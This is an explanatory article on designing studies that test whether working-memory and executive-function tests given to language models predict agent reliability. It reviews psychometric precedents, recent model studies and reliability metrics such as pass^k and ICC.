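# Designing studies that test whether cognitive diagnostics of language models predict agent reliability

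## What a predictive-validity study is and what it has to show

A predictive-validity study checks whether test scores predict an outcome that the researcher measures separately. Employers use such studies to learn whether an aptitude test predicts applicants' job performance, and universities do the same for entrance exams. Researchers now give large language models adapted psychological tests of working memory, attention and executive function (the control of one's own thinking, for example in switching between rules), and readers often take a high score as a sign that the model will work dependably on long tasks. That inference is justified only if higher-scoring models tend to be more dependable, which has to be tested.

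A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of things and adapting to intermediate results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop in which the model acts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the layer that decides when the agent stops and how it handles errors, and counts instructions and tools as "scaffolding".

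A long task has many steps that depend on one another. An agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database may read two hundred files, rewrite some of them, run checks and go back when a check fails. An early mistake about which records it has already moved can make all the later steps go wrong. Agent reliability is how dependably an agent succeeds at such tasks across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over many steps. It differs from the average success rate, because two agents can both succeed in half of their attempts when one always completes the same half of the tasks and the other completes each task half the time.

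A cognitive diagnostic is a short controlled test of one capacity, usually adapted from a test for people. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete item from one such test. Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, Leo loses 2, then Leo loses 3. The prompt asks how many points Leo has and requires only the final number, which is 12. A tight limit on answer length leaves little room for written steps. A person doing this mentally would use working memory, which briefly holds and updates information. An agent also has to keep track of a changing state, so a model that loses count after three updates might plausibly lose track of customer records too. But an agent may work for hours with tools and notes, which is very different from doing three lines of arithmetic.

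### Constructs, criteria and coefficients

Working memory is a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The criterion is the outcome that the test should predict, here a measure of agent reliability. In what Cronbach and Meehl call a criterion-oriented study, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects and computes the correlation between them, called the validity coefficient. The study concerns predictive validity if the investigator measures the criterion some time after giving the test, and concurrent validity if the investigator does both at essentially the same time.

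In studies of people, the delay between the test and the criterion measurement matters because a new employee learns, tires or changes jobs in the meantime. Time alone changes little for a model with fixed weights. A prediction about such a model is a real forecast when the researcher commits to it before anyone has looked at the criterion.

Two coefficients are in common use. Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

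r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is the diagnostic score, y the criterion, and x̄ and ȳ their means. Kendall's tau uses only rank order. It takes every pair of models and asks whether the one with the higher diagnostic score is also the more reliable agent (a concordant pair) or the less reliable one (a discordant pair). Without ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

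Both run from −1 to 1. Five invented models show how they differ.

| Model | Diagnostic score (%) | Agent reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 55 |

Pearson's r is .89. Of the ten pairs, eight are concordant and two (B with C and D with E) are discordant, so tau is .60. This means that the model with the better diagnostic score is the more reliable agent in 80% of pairs. Tau is usually smaller than r for the same relation (with normally distributed measures, an r of .50 corresponds to a tau of .33), so a tau from a study of models is not directly comparable with an r from the literature on people. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. With five models, even an r of .89 is weak evidence, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about .02 to .99.

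A correlation between a test and an outcome can be sound even if the test doesn't measure what researchers say it does. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. Reporting that correlation requires no interpretation of X, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does require a defense, because X might measure academic aspiration instead. The investigator would then have to check, for example, whether X also correlates with other people's ratings of tenseness, or whether the result changes when an economic threat replaces the examination.

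Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct a nomological network, and they require that at least some of these relations involve things one can observe. For working memory in models, the network might include the predictions that accuracy falls as updates accumulate, that scores correlate much more strongly with other tests of updating than with single-step arithmetic, and that low-scoring models fail most on agent tasks whose state changes often. One failed prediction is not enough to tell whether the diagnostic, the criterion or the idea of the capacity is at fault, but researchers have to give up a claim that keeps failing.

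### Three claims that need different evidence

"The diagnostic predicts agent reliability" can mean that its scores correlate with reliability, that they add predictive information beyond general ability and model size, or that the diagnosed capacity makes agents reliable. Writers easily shift between these meanings because the same scatter plot can illustrate all three.

A correlation is enough for anyone who wants a cheap screening test. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the block test predicts something that matters to the employer. A clearly positive correlation between the diagnostic and a separate criterion would support the claim that the diagnostic is predictive, if the sample resembles the models people need to make decisions about. A correlation near zero with a narrow interval around it would refute the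 claim, if the measures are not mostly noise. A non-significant result from a dozen models would not refute it, because that result is compatible with a strong relation as well as with none.

Incremental validity is harder to show because the diagnostic must add to what general ability and model size already predict. General ability is the dimension along which most test scores of language models rise and fall together, and larger models tend to have more of it. Suppose that a working-memory diagnostic correlates .80 with general ability and that agent reliability correlates .75 with general ability. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of .80 × .75 = .60 between the diagnostic and reliability, even if working memory contributed nothing. Evidence that working memory does contribute would be that adding the diagnostic to general ability and size improves forecasts for models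 outside the fitted sample, and that a discriminant control (a similar test that doesn't require updating) forecasts less well. If the gain disappears once the researcher measures general ability properly, or if the control forecasts just as well, the claim fails, and a developer who already has ordinary benchmark scores can skip the diagnostic.

A developer who hopes to make an agent more reliable by improving its working memory needs the causal claim to be true. Correlations across models cannot establish that claim, however many variables the analysis holds constant, so researchers have to intervene on a model. If the claim is true, degrading the capacity while leaving the rest of the model as intact as possible should lower both the diagnostic score and agent reliability, and reliability should fall by more than it does after an equally large disturbance of something else. If the diagnostic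 score drops sharply but the agent's reliability does not change, its reliability in those tasks did not depend on that capacity. Cronbach and Meehl counted such experiments as evidence on validity. They cite Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but not on conventional verbal tests, and argued from this that the maze was the better measure of planfulness.

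They also discuss coaching, an intervention in the other direction. Coaching that raises both test scores and school performance supports the validity of a test of intellectual functioning, while coaching that raises only the scores counts against it. The same two outcomes are possible when a developer trains a model on score-tracking puzzles.

A cognitive capacity can affect agents' reliability even when the two are uncorrelated across models. If every model in a sample has ample working memory for the tasks, differences in working memory will not predict reliability, although removing it would make every agent fail. So a null correlation among strong models does not show that agents don't use the capacity.

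### What happened with tests on people

Psychologists have run predictive-validity studies on people, and on two well-studied questions the later estimates were lower than the early ones or than theory had suggested. The better known question is how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter, in a much-cited 1998 review, put the validity of these tests at .51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that such validities are considerably lower than the field had believed, and estimated .31 for ability tests.

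The gap comes from a statistical correction. According to Sackett and colleagues, the mean observed correlation between test and job performance was .28 in the American employment studies behind the old figure. Job performance was usually measured by supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. The original analysis put their repeatability at .60, and dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36. It then corrected for range restriction. Employers see the performance only of the people they hired, who may differ less in ability than the applicants did, and a narrower range shrinks a correlation. This step raised the estimate by 42%, to .51. Sackett and colleagues keep the correction for noise but reject the one for range. The employers had not hired on the test, so the range of ability could have shrunk that much only if whatever they did hire on correlated at least .80 with ability. The highest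 correlations between selection methods that Sackett and colleagues could find were around .50. With further European data included in the average, the estimate is .31, and structured interviews, at .42, rank first among the methods they compare.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reports a still lower correlation. It uses only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and finds an observed correlation of .16 and a corrected one of .22. The estimated share of the variance in job performance that cognitive ability accounts for has fallen from about 26% to about 5%.

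Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) dispute this demotion in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* and still argue for using the tests in selection. The most relevant objection here concerns the criterion. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites the US Army's Project A, where general mental ability correlated .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but .65 with general soldiering proficiency, both after correction for range restriction. The same test can look like a weak or a strong predictor depending on how job performance is measured, so any coefficient for a diagnostic of language models depends on the chosen measure of agent reliability as well as on the diagnostic.

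The other precedent is closer in content to cognitive diagnostics. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 adults 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires. Many of these measured self-regulation, the ability to steer one's behaviour towards longer-term goals. Participants also reported on matters such as their drinking, smoking, health and income, which the researchers condensed into eight outcomes. They fitted models to predict these outcomes on some participants and tested the models on others. The questionnaires accounted for 10% of the variance in outcomes on average and 29% at best, compared with 1% and 6% for the tasks.

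Noise cannot fully explain why the tasks predicted outcomes so poorly. Individual task measures had a mean repeatability of only .45, against .80 for the questionnaires, but the forecasts above use five broader scores that Eisenberg and colleagues built from the task measures, and those were highly repeatable. The researchers suggest that the tasks may not tap the functions that matter for these outcomes, or that contrived laboratory tasks may reveal little about behaviour outside the laboratory. The comparison does favour the questionnaires, because the outcomes were also self-reported. The tasks' own poor predictions are harder to explain, and they raise the same doubt about similar tasks adapted for language models.

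### Why models are an unusual population

Few language models are available to test. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave adaptations of 13 human tasks to 54 open-weight models. That is more models than in any of the six comparable evaluations it lists, but only about a tenth of the number of people in the study of self-regulation. The 54 models also come from only 23 families. Models in a family can share base weights, training data or recipes, and a model can also be trained on the outputs of a model from another family. If four models from one family do well on both the diagnostic and the agent tasks, the calculation may count a single successful recipe four times.

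The models in the panel range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a ratio of nearly 400. Most abilities rise together across such a wide range, so a high correlation is easy to get. This is the opposite of the problem in personnel selection, where the worry was that the range had become too narrow. Suppose a diagnostic correlates .80 with agent reliability across the full range. That figure is correct, but it mostly reflects differences between models that are obvious without a diagnostic. A developer choosing among strong candidates, whose diagnostic scores spread only a third as widely, would find a correlation of about .41, under the usual assumption of a straight-line relation with even scatter.

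Models are much better subjects than people for repeated testing, because a researcher can change one thing and give a model the same items again without it remembering the first session. When Hou and colleagues reran their score-tracking items with more room to answer and an instruction to write out the steps, accuracy across 18 models rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. A researcher can also hide part of the input, lengthen the list of updates or overwrite part of the network, then restore the model and use it as its own control. Porteus could not undo his patients' operations and repeat the maze test. Because results can change with the testing conditions, a diagnostic score belongs to a model under a particular protocol, just as agent reliability belongs to a model in a particular harness. A validity coefficient therefore depends on the protocol and the harness as well as the models.

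## What existing studies have correlated

The closest thing to a predictive-validity study of a cognitive diagnostic is the paper behind the score-tracking item about Leo, James and Carol. It exists in two versions with different data, so anyone citing a figure needs to know which version it comes from. In the first, from March 2026, Hou and colleagues reported that models which tracked state well also did well at agent tasks, and that a similar test that did not require tracking showed no such relation. In the later version, retitled *WMIP*, scores on plain arithmetic predicted tool use at least as well as tracking scores did.

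### The March version

Hou and colleagues gave the probe to 20 open-weight models. Each item listed updates to a state and asked for the resulting state, which models had to give without writing intermediate steps. The same models attempted ten agent tasks, once each. Kendall's tau between probe score and agent score was .612 (95% interval .360 to .814). Excluding ties, the model with the higher probe score also had the higher agent score in about 81% of pairs (95% interval 68% to 91%).

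The researchers then computed partial taus, which measure the rank agreement that remains when one or more other variables are held constant. The partial tau was .503 controlling for the logarithm of the parameter count, .411 controlling for scores on a separate completion battery, and .389 controlling for both. Controlling for both therefore removed more than a third of the original agreement. The rest is hard to interpret because a partial correlation removes the effect of general ability only to the extent that the control variables capture it.

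The more direct evidence for state tracking came from control tests. In a cancellation control, the updates undo one another, so a model can answer correctly without accumulating anything. Scores on this control had almost no correlation with the agent scores (tau = −.031). A control with a single arithmetic step had a tau of .411. Both values were lower than the probe's .612, as expected if the probe predicts agent scores because it requires state tracking.

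That comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the controls use 15 models and the .612 is based on 20. Recomputing tau from the rounded per-model scores that Hou and colleagues published gives .626 for all 20 models, close to their own figure, but only .485 for the 15 larger ones. The difference comes from pairs that include at least one of the five smallest models, which make up 85 of the 190 pairs in the whole panel. Ignoring ties, concordant pairs outnumber discordant ones by about .626 × 190 ≈ 119 in the whole panel and by about .485 × 105 ≈ 51 among the larger models. The remaining surplus of 68 in the 85 pairs with a small model gives a tau of .80. The probe therefore ordered nine in ten of those pairs correctly, compared with about three in four of the others.

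A very small model is likely to be bad at both tracking and agent tasks, so pairs that match one with a larger model are easy to order correctly. On a panel of 15 models, the probe's tau is .485 and single-step arithmetic's is .411, which means the probe orders about four more of the 105 pairs correctly. Only the cancellation control has a tau far from the probe's.

Six of the 20 models belong to the Qwen family, and within that group tau was .894. Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between them, but not size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, probe score and agent score both rise with size. Anything that improves with size would have produced the same ranking, including skills unrelated to tracking. The six models are also not independent cases, since they come from one family.

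### A new panel and a public leaderboard

For the later version, Hou and colleagues tested 18 models, ten on their own hardware and eight through commercial interfaces, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The core test had 60 items with three, five or seven updates. Each answer could use at most 16 tokens (word fragments) and had to contain exactly one integer. Two control tests applied the same answer rules. One had 90 items with a single arithmetic step, and the other had 100 cancellation items, in which neighbouring updates leave no net change.

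The researchers took scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rather than running their own agent tasks. This public leaderboard ranks how well models call external functions, including in conversations where earlier calls change the conditions for later ones. It shares no items with the probe. The scores come from a December 2025 snapshot that was public before the researchers ran the new tests, so the result is an association with a known outcome, not a forecast.

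Single-step arithmetic had the highest tau with the overall leaderboard score, at .716 (95% interval .532 to .856), followed by the core items at .449 (.042 to .836) and cancellation at .270 (−.135 to .683). The order was the same for multi-turn use, where tau was .740 for arithmetic, .417 for the core items and .290 for cancellation, and for agentic tasks, where the values were .687, .449 and .296.

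Many models tied on some of these tests, so Hou and colleagues used a version of tau that allows for ties, called tau-b:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √[(N − Tx)(N − Ty)]

where N is the number of pairs, here 153, and Tx and Ty are the numbers of pairs tied on the test and on the leaderboard. The published scores and coefficients are enough to work back to the pairs behind each figure. The table does this for the overall leaderboard score. Its last row is for the rerun with written steps, which allowed 512 tokens.

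| Test | Models with full marks | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | Pairs tied on the test | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tracking items | 0 | 109 | 41 | 3 | .449 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 8 | 112 | 13 | 28 | .716 |
| Cancellation | 2 | 96 | 55 | 2 | .270 |
| Core items with written steps | 12 | 80 | 7 | 66 | .633 |

For arithmetic, the coefficient is (112 − 13) / √(125 × 153) = .716. Eight of the 18 models answered all 90 arithmetic items correctly, so the test cannot rank those eight. The high coefficient comes entirely from ordering the ten weaker models and placing them below the eight. Because the panel ranges from a 350-million-parameter model to GPT-5.2, picking out the weak models is enough to produce a high coefficient.

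Twelve models got every item right when they could write out their steps, and tau between the probe and tool use was still .633. Writing down intermediate values removes most of the demand that the probe was built to impose. If holding a state without notes were what linked the probe to tool use, one would expect the relation to weaken in this condition. The estimate rose instead, although the difference from the core protocol is very uncertain (.184, with an interval from −.190 to .559).

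### Why the arithmetic control matters

A core item with five updates requires the model to read an instruction, add and subtract small numbers, carry the result of each update into the next, and reply in a specified format. A single-step item requires all of this except carrying results forward. If carrying results forward is the skill that predicts tool use, core items should predict tool use better than single-step items do.

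Hou and colleagues tested this with a paired bootstrap. They drew 18 models from their panel with replacement 10,000 times and computed the difference between the two taus on each draw. Both taus come from the same draw, so the effect of an unusual selection of models partly cancels out in the difference. For the overall score, core minus arithmetic was −.267, with an interval from −.661 to .094, and core minus cancellation was .179, with an interval from −.092 to .502. The intervals for the multi-turn and agentic scores also included zero.

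These results remove the evidence that state tracking in particular predicts leaderboard scores. Tracking may still matter, since the interval for its comparison with arithmetic runs from a large disadvantage to a small advantage. But arithmetic skill, format compliance and general ability are enough to explain a positive correlation between the core items and the leaderboard.

The 16-token limit made the comparison somewhat unfair to the probe, because it lowered two strong models' probe scores without affecting the arithmetic control. Four models reached the limit on most of the 60 core items: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 60, Falcon3-3B on 54, Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 and Qwen3-4B on 40. Sonnet answered none of the core items correctly and Opus answered 14, but both answered all 60 correctly when allowed more tokens. Both also answered all 90 arithmetic items correctly.

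When Hou and colleagues left out the four models, the difference between core and arithmetic became slightly positive, at .096 for the overall score, .005 for multi-turn use and .098 for agentic tasks. Leaving out only Anthropic's three models changed the overall difference from −.267 to .011. The core items' taus with the leaderboard stayed positive whichever provider they removed, ranging from .325 to .702. Pearson correlations were also higher for the probe than for the cancellation items, by .269 to .336, and in this comparison all three intervals lay above zero.

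Much of arithmetic's apparent advantage therefore comes from answers that were cut short. Correcting this only brings the probe level with arithmetic, while the claim about tracking requires the probe to do better. In these checks, every interval for core minus arithmetic still includes zero. When the leaderboard was split into 15 subcategories, the core was not clearly better than either control in any of them, and it was clearly worse than arithmetic in three.

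Another result gives mild support to the idea that tracking matters as a broader skill. Hou and colleagues also tested whether models could keep up with changes in permissions, inventories and numbers of meetings. Scores on this test had a correlation of .695 or .708 with the overall leaderboard score, depending on the scoring rule. That is about as high as the correlation for single-step arithmetic, though most of the items involve no arithmetic. But the researchers did not test the difference between this correlation and the others, and any test that separates weak models from strong ones would correlate equally well in this panel.

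The later version used different models and control items and replaced the ten agent tasks with a leaderboard, so it would be wrong to call it a failed replication. Any of these changes could have moved the cancellation control from −.031 to .270 or the arithmetic control from .411 to .716. Both versions found a positive association between the probe and a measure of agent success, but its size is very uncertain. Neither measure shows how dependably a model succeeds when it repeats a task, so the association concerns average success more than agent reliability. Hou and colleagues recommend the probe for finding where answers begin to degrade, and advise against using it as a substitute for evaluating tool use.

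### Cognitive tests against dialogue games

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared many more abilities on fewer models. They gave existing tests for eleven abilities to eight open-weight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For working memory they used a 3-back task, in which the model sees a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter three places earlier. For cognitive flexibility they used card sorting and a task that switches between letters and numbers.

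The outcomes were two standard question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and a set of dialogue games. The games are closer to agent work than the benchmarks are, because a model has to pursue a goal over several turns. In Private/Shared, for example, a customer fills in a form by talking to a service agent, and after each turn a third party asks the customer what the service agent already knows. The customer has to keep track of what it has disclosed.

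Working memory correlated with success at Private/Shared (tau = .62) and with MMLU (tau = .50). The first correlation was significant at the 5% level, and the second fell just short. The researchers concluded that working memory is significantly correlated only with games. But eight models form only 28 pairs, and reordering one or two of them is enough to move tau from .50 to .62. The difference in significance is therefore poor evidence that working memory relates differently to Private/Shared and to MMLU.

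The rest of the Private/Shared results also make a specific role for working memory doubtful. The test of emotional intelligence, which asks a model to rate the feelings of a character in a short dialogue, correlated .98 with success at the game. IFEval, a benchmark of how exactly models follow instructions, correlated .69. I see no obvious reason why rating feelings should matter more than memory for knowing which parts of a form one has filled in. A simpler explanation is that all these tests rank the eight models roughly by general quality. IFEval correlated between .62 and .76 with each of the five games in the results matrix, so a developer could have predicted the games about as well from instruction-following alone.

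The cognitive flexibility tests correlated much more weakly with the games, from .07 with Taboo to .40 with a game that involves identifying one of three grids. With so few models, the true correlations could be moderate or zero.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eleven abilities and seven outcomes make 77 correlations, and about four would be expected to pass a 5% threshold even if no ability were related to any outcome. Momentè and colleagues call the analysis speculative, mainly because they had to rely on tests that were not carefully designed for language models. *WMIP* cites a higher figure from the same study, a rank correlation of .72 between the 3-back task and the games across nine models. This association is promising, but as with the coefficients from eight models, the study does not separate working memory from general ability.

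### Working memory against card sorting

In people, working-memory scores correlate with scores on other tests of executive function. Showing the same correlation in language models is a weaker requirement than predicting agent success. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six models from three families and reported that they did not find it.

The main test of flexibility was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The model sorts 102 cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. It is told after each card whether it was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Of the short tests in these studies, this one most resembles an agent's situation, because an agent also acts, gets feedback and has to revise its plan. Healthy adults sort 77% of cards correctly. The six models sorted 12% to 32% correctly with instructions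 adapted from the human version, and 28% to 50% when the prompt also explained the possible rules and a strategy for finding the right one.

The table shows these results beside scores on two of the memory tests. In one, the model repeats 15 digits in reverse order. In the other, operation span, it checks sums while remembering numbers. All figures are percent correct.

| Model | 15 digits in reverse | Operation span | Card sorting, human instructions | Card sorting, strategy given |
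|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 93 | 12 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59 | 92 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 99 | 31 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83 | 99 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 96 | 30 | 39 |
| Qwen2-72B | 51 | 93 | 32 | 48 |

With the human instructions, five of the six models score between 30% and 32%. Choosing one of the three rules at random for every card would give about 33%. If nearly all the models score at chance, their scores contain little information about flexibility and almost no variation that could correlate with working memory. The tau-b between reversed digits and this version of card sorting, computed from the table, is .30.

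The strategy prompt spreads out the models' scores, and the same computation then gives .60, with twelve of the fifteen pairs of models in the right order. This isn't statistically significant, but with only six models, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least fourteen pairs to be in the right order. These data therefore don't establish that there is no association, and they are compatible with a substantial one.

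A tau of .60 would also not establish that memory supports flexibility, because model size alone could produce much of the agreement. In each of the three families, the larger model is better at both reversing digits and card sorting with a strategy. The larger Qwen2.5 models were likewise better at everything Hou and colleagues measured in March, and de Langis and colleagues found a correlation of .82 between parameter count and average memory span.

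The choice of memory test also changes the result. Under the strategy prompt, the tau-b between memory and card sorting is .60 with reversed digits but −.07 with operation span. All six models score between 92% and 99% on operation span, so differences of a few points decide their ranking. Both memory tests are standard for people, and a researcher who used only one could report a fairly strong relation or none, depending on the choice.

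### Questionnaires against behaviour

The studies discussed so far compared tests that have right and wrong answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examined questionnaires, in which a model rates how much it agrees with a statement. The questionnaires covered sexism, racism and morality, which are very different from working memory, but the study is useful because it paired each questionnaire with behaviour that the researchers measured separately, in 17 models.

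The sexism test compared models' agreement with statements about women to the wording of reference letters they wrote for men and women. The racism test measured whether models recommended more prosperous neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users with otherwise identical profiles, when the users were moving to large American cities. In the morality test, models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and another language model judged which values the advice supported.

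The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Scores were acceptably consistent when the wording changed slightly, though much less so when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. The scores also related to one another as Jung and colleagues expected from theory and earlier studies of people, for instance between sexism and racism. But they did not match the models' behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, some correlations between scores and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so in those cases models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more biased way.

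These results don't carry over directly to cognitive diagnostics. A model can be trained to disagree with a sexist statement without changing how it writes letters, but it can't get a sum right merely by endorsing the correct attitude. The tests of self-regulation in people also gave the opposite result, with questionnaires predicting outcomes better than tasks did. The danger of stopping at correlations between tests does carry over. If Jung and colleagues had compared their questionnaires only with one another, they would have had reason to trust them. They discovered the mismatch because they also measured what the models did.

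## Defining and measuring agent reliability as the criterion

Hou and colleagues used agent tasks and a leaderboard as outcomes, both of which measure average success. Researchers have proposed several measures that come closer to reliability, and these can rank the same agents differently.

### Twelve metrics and their relation to accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest set of measures. It takes four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Its twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

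| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Action types | 1 − average divergence between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 − average edit distance between the runs' action sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
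| Robustness | Tool faults | min(accuracy with faults / baseline accuracy, 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, within bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
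| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with violations, from .25 (low) to 1 (high) |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately because an average would hide catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

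The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent talks to a user and issues refunds or changes bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of tools and data, and asked agents afterwards how confident they were. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

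Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Agents took similar types of action from run to run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures.

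Despite these small gains, agents with higher accuracy also tend to have higher overall reliability. The same researchers publish scores for their 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The correlation between accuracy and overall reliability, computed from those rounded scores, is .92. Accuracy correlates .93 with the Brier score, but only .43 with outcome consistency and .31 with robustness. The overall score is therefore related to accuracy mainly through its predictability component.

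The formula explains much of this. Suppose two agents always report 90% confidence. If one succeeds on 80% of tasks, its Brier score is 1 − (.8 × .01 + .2 × .81) = .83. If the other succeeds on 30%, its score is .43. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, and the difference in scores comes entirely from their success rates. If the overall score were the criterion, a diagnostic that predicted only average success would still appear to predict agent reliability.

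### Success on every run

Outcome consistency is more clearly distinct from accuracy, but agents that consistently fail also score high on it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores (2 × .9 − 1)² = .64, and so does an agent that fails 90% of the time on every task. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of .80, while an agent that solves 71.1% has .71. The metric helps in deciding whether a rerun is worthwhile, but it would be misleading as the main criterion because a diagnostic could correlate with it by identifying agents that nearly always fail.

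A measure called pass^k avoids this problem by counting only success. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task and runs are independent, then

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts (pass^8) is .9⁸ = .43. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success is still .90, but pass^8 is (1 + .8⁸)/2 = .58. The difference can be much larger in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and on all eight attempts in 25% of cases. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have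 succeeded almost every time on a sizeable share of the tasks.

A third option is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting beside accuracy. It divides the variance of an agent's results into a part between tasks (σb²), because some are harder than others, and a part between runs of the same task (σw²):

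ICC = σb² / (σb² + σw²).

Two agents with 73% accuracy can have ICCs of .66 and .30, in which case the second agent's results would vary much more from run to run. GPT-4o had an ICC of .304 on GAIA's hardest tasks, so about 70% of the variance in its results came from differences between runs.

The table applies all of these measures to five invented agents.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^8 | ICC |
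|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | .90 | .64 | .43 | 0 |
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% chance on the rest | .90 | .68 | .58 | .11 |
| Certain on nine tasks in ten, never succeeds on the tenth | .90 | 1.00 | .90 | 1 |
| 10% chance on every task | .10 | .64 | .00 | 0 |
| Never succeeds | .00 | 1.00 | .00 | undefined |

The ICC is 0 for the first agent, even though it nearly always succeeds, because its tasks don't differ in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty. The ICC is therefore better for describing one agent on one set of tasks than for ranking agents. Pass^8 is the only measure that places the two failing agents last and also ranks the first three in the order that a user who needs the same job done every day would want.

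Still, pass^k falls close to zero for weak models. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^8 of .004, so in a panel with many weak models, many scores would be too close together for a diagnostic to predict their differences. A smaller k spreads these models out more. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. This requires at least k runs, and researchers can report the whole curve from k = 1 to k = n.

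The outcome consistency score also depends on the number of runs. If C is an agent's true consistency, its expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it scores .20 on average. Comparisons between models therefore need either the same number of runs for each model or the corrected score, (K × score − 1)/(K − 1). The preprint by Rabanser and colleagues had a different error, which gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. Princeton corrected it after several readers pointed it out.

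### Ratios to a low baseline

The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by baseline accuracy. Suppose an agent solves 5 of 100 tasks at baseline and 4 after someone rewords the instructions. Its robustness is .80, the same as that of an agent that drops from 80 tasks to 64. Losing one more task would lower the first agent's score to .60 but the second's only to .79. An agent that solves nothing at baseline has no score.

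The cap at 1 biases the ratio downward. If rewording has no real effect, the second count will be higher than the first about as often as it is lower. The cap turns the increases into 1 but keeps the decreases, so the average comes out below 1, and further below for agents with few successes. A ratio of totals also does not show changes in individual tasks. An agent that solves 20 tasks at baseline and 20 entirely different ones after rewording gets a perfect robustness score.

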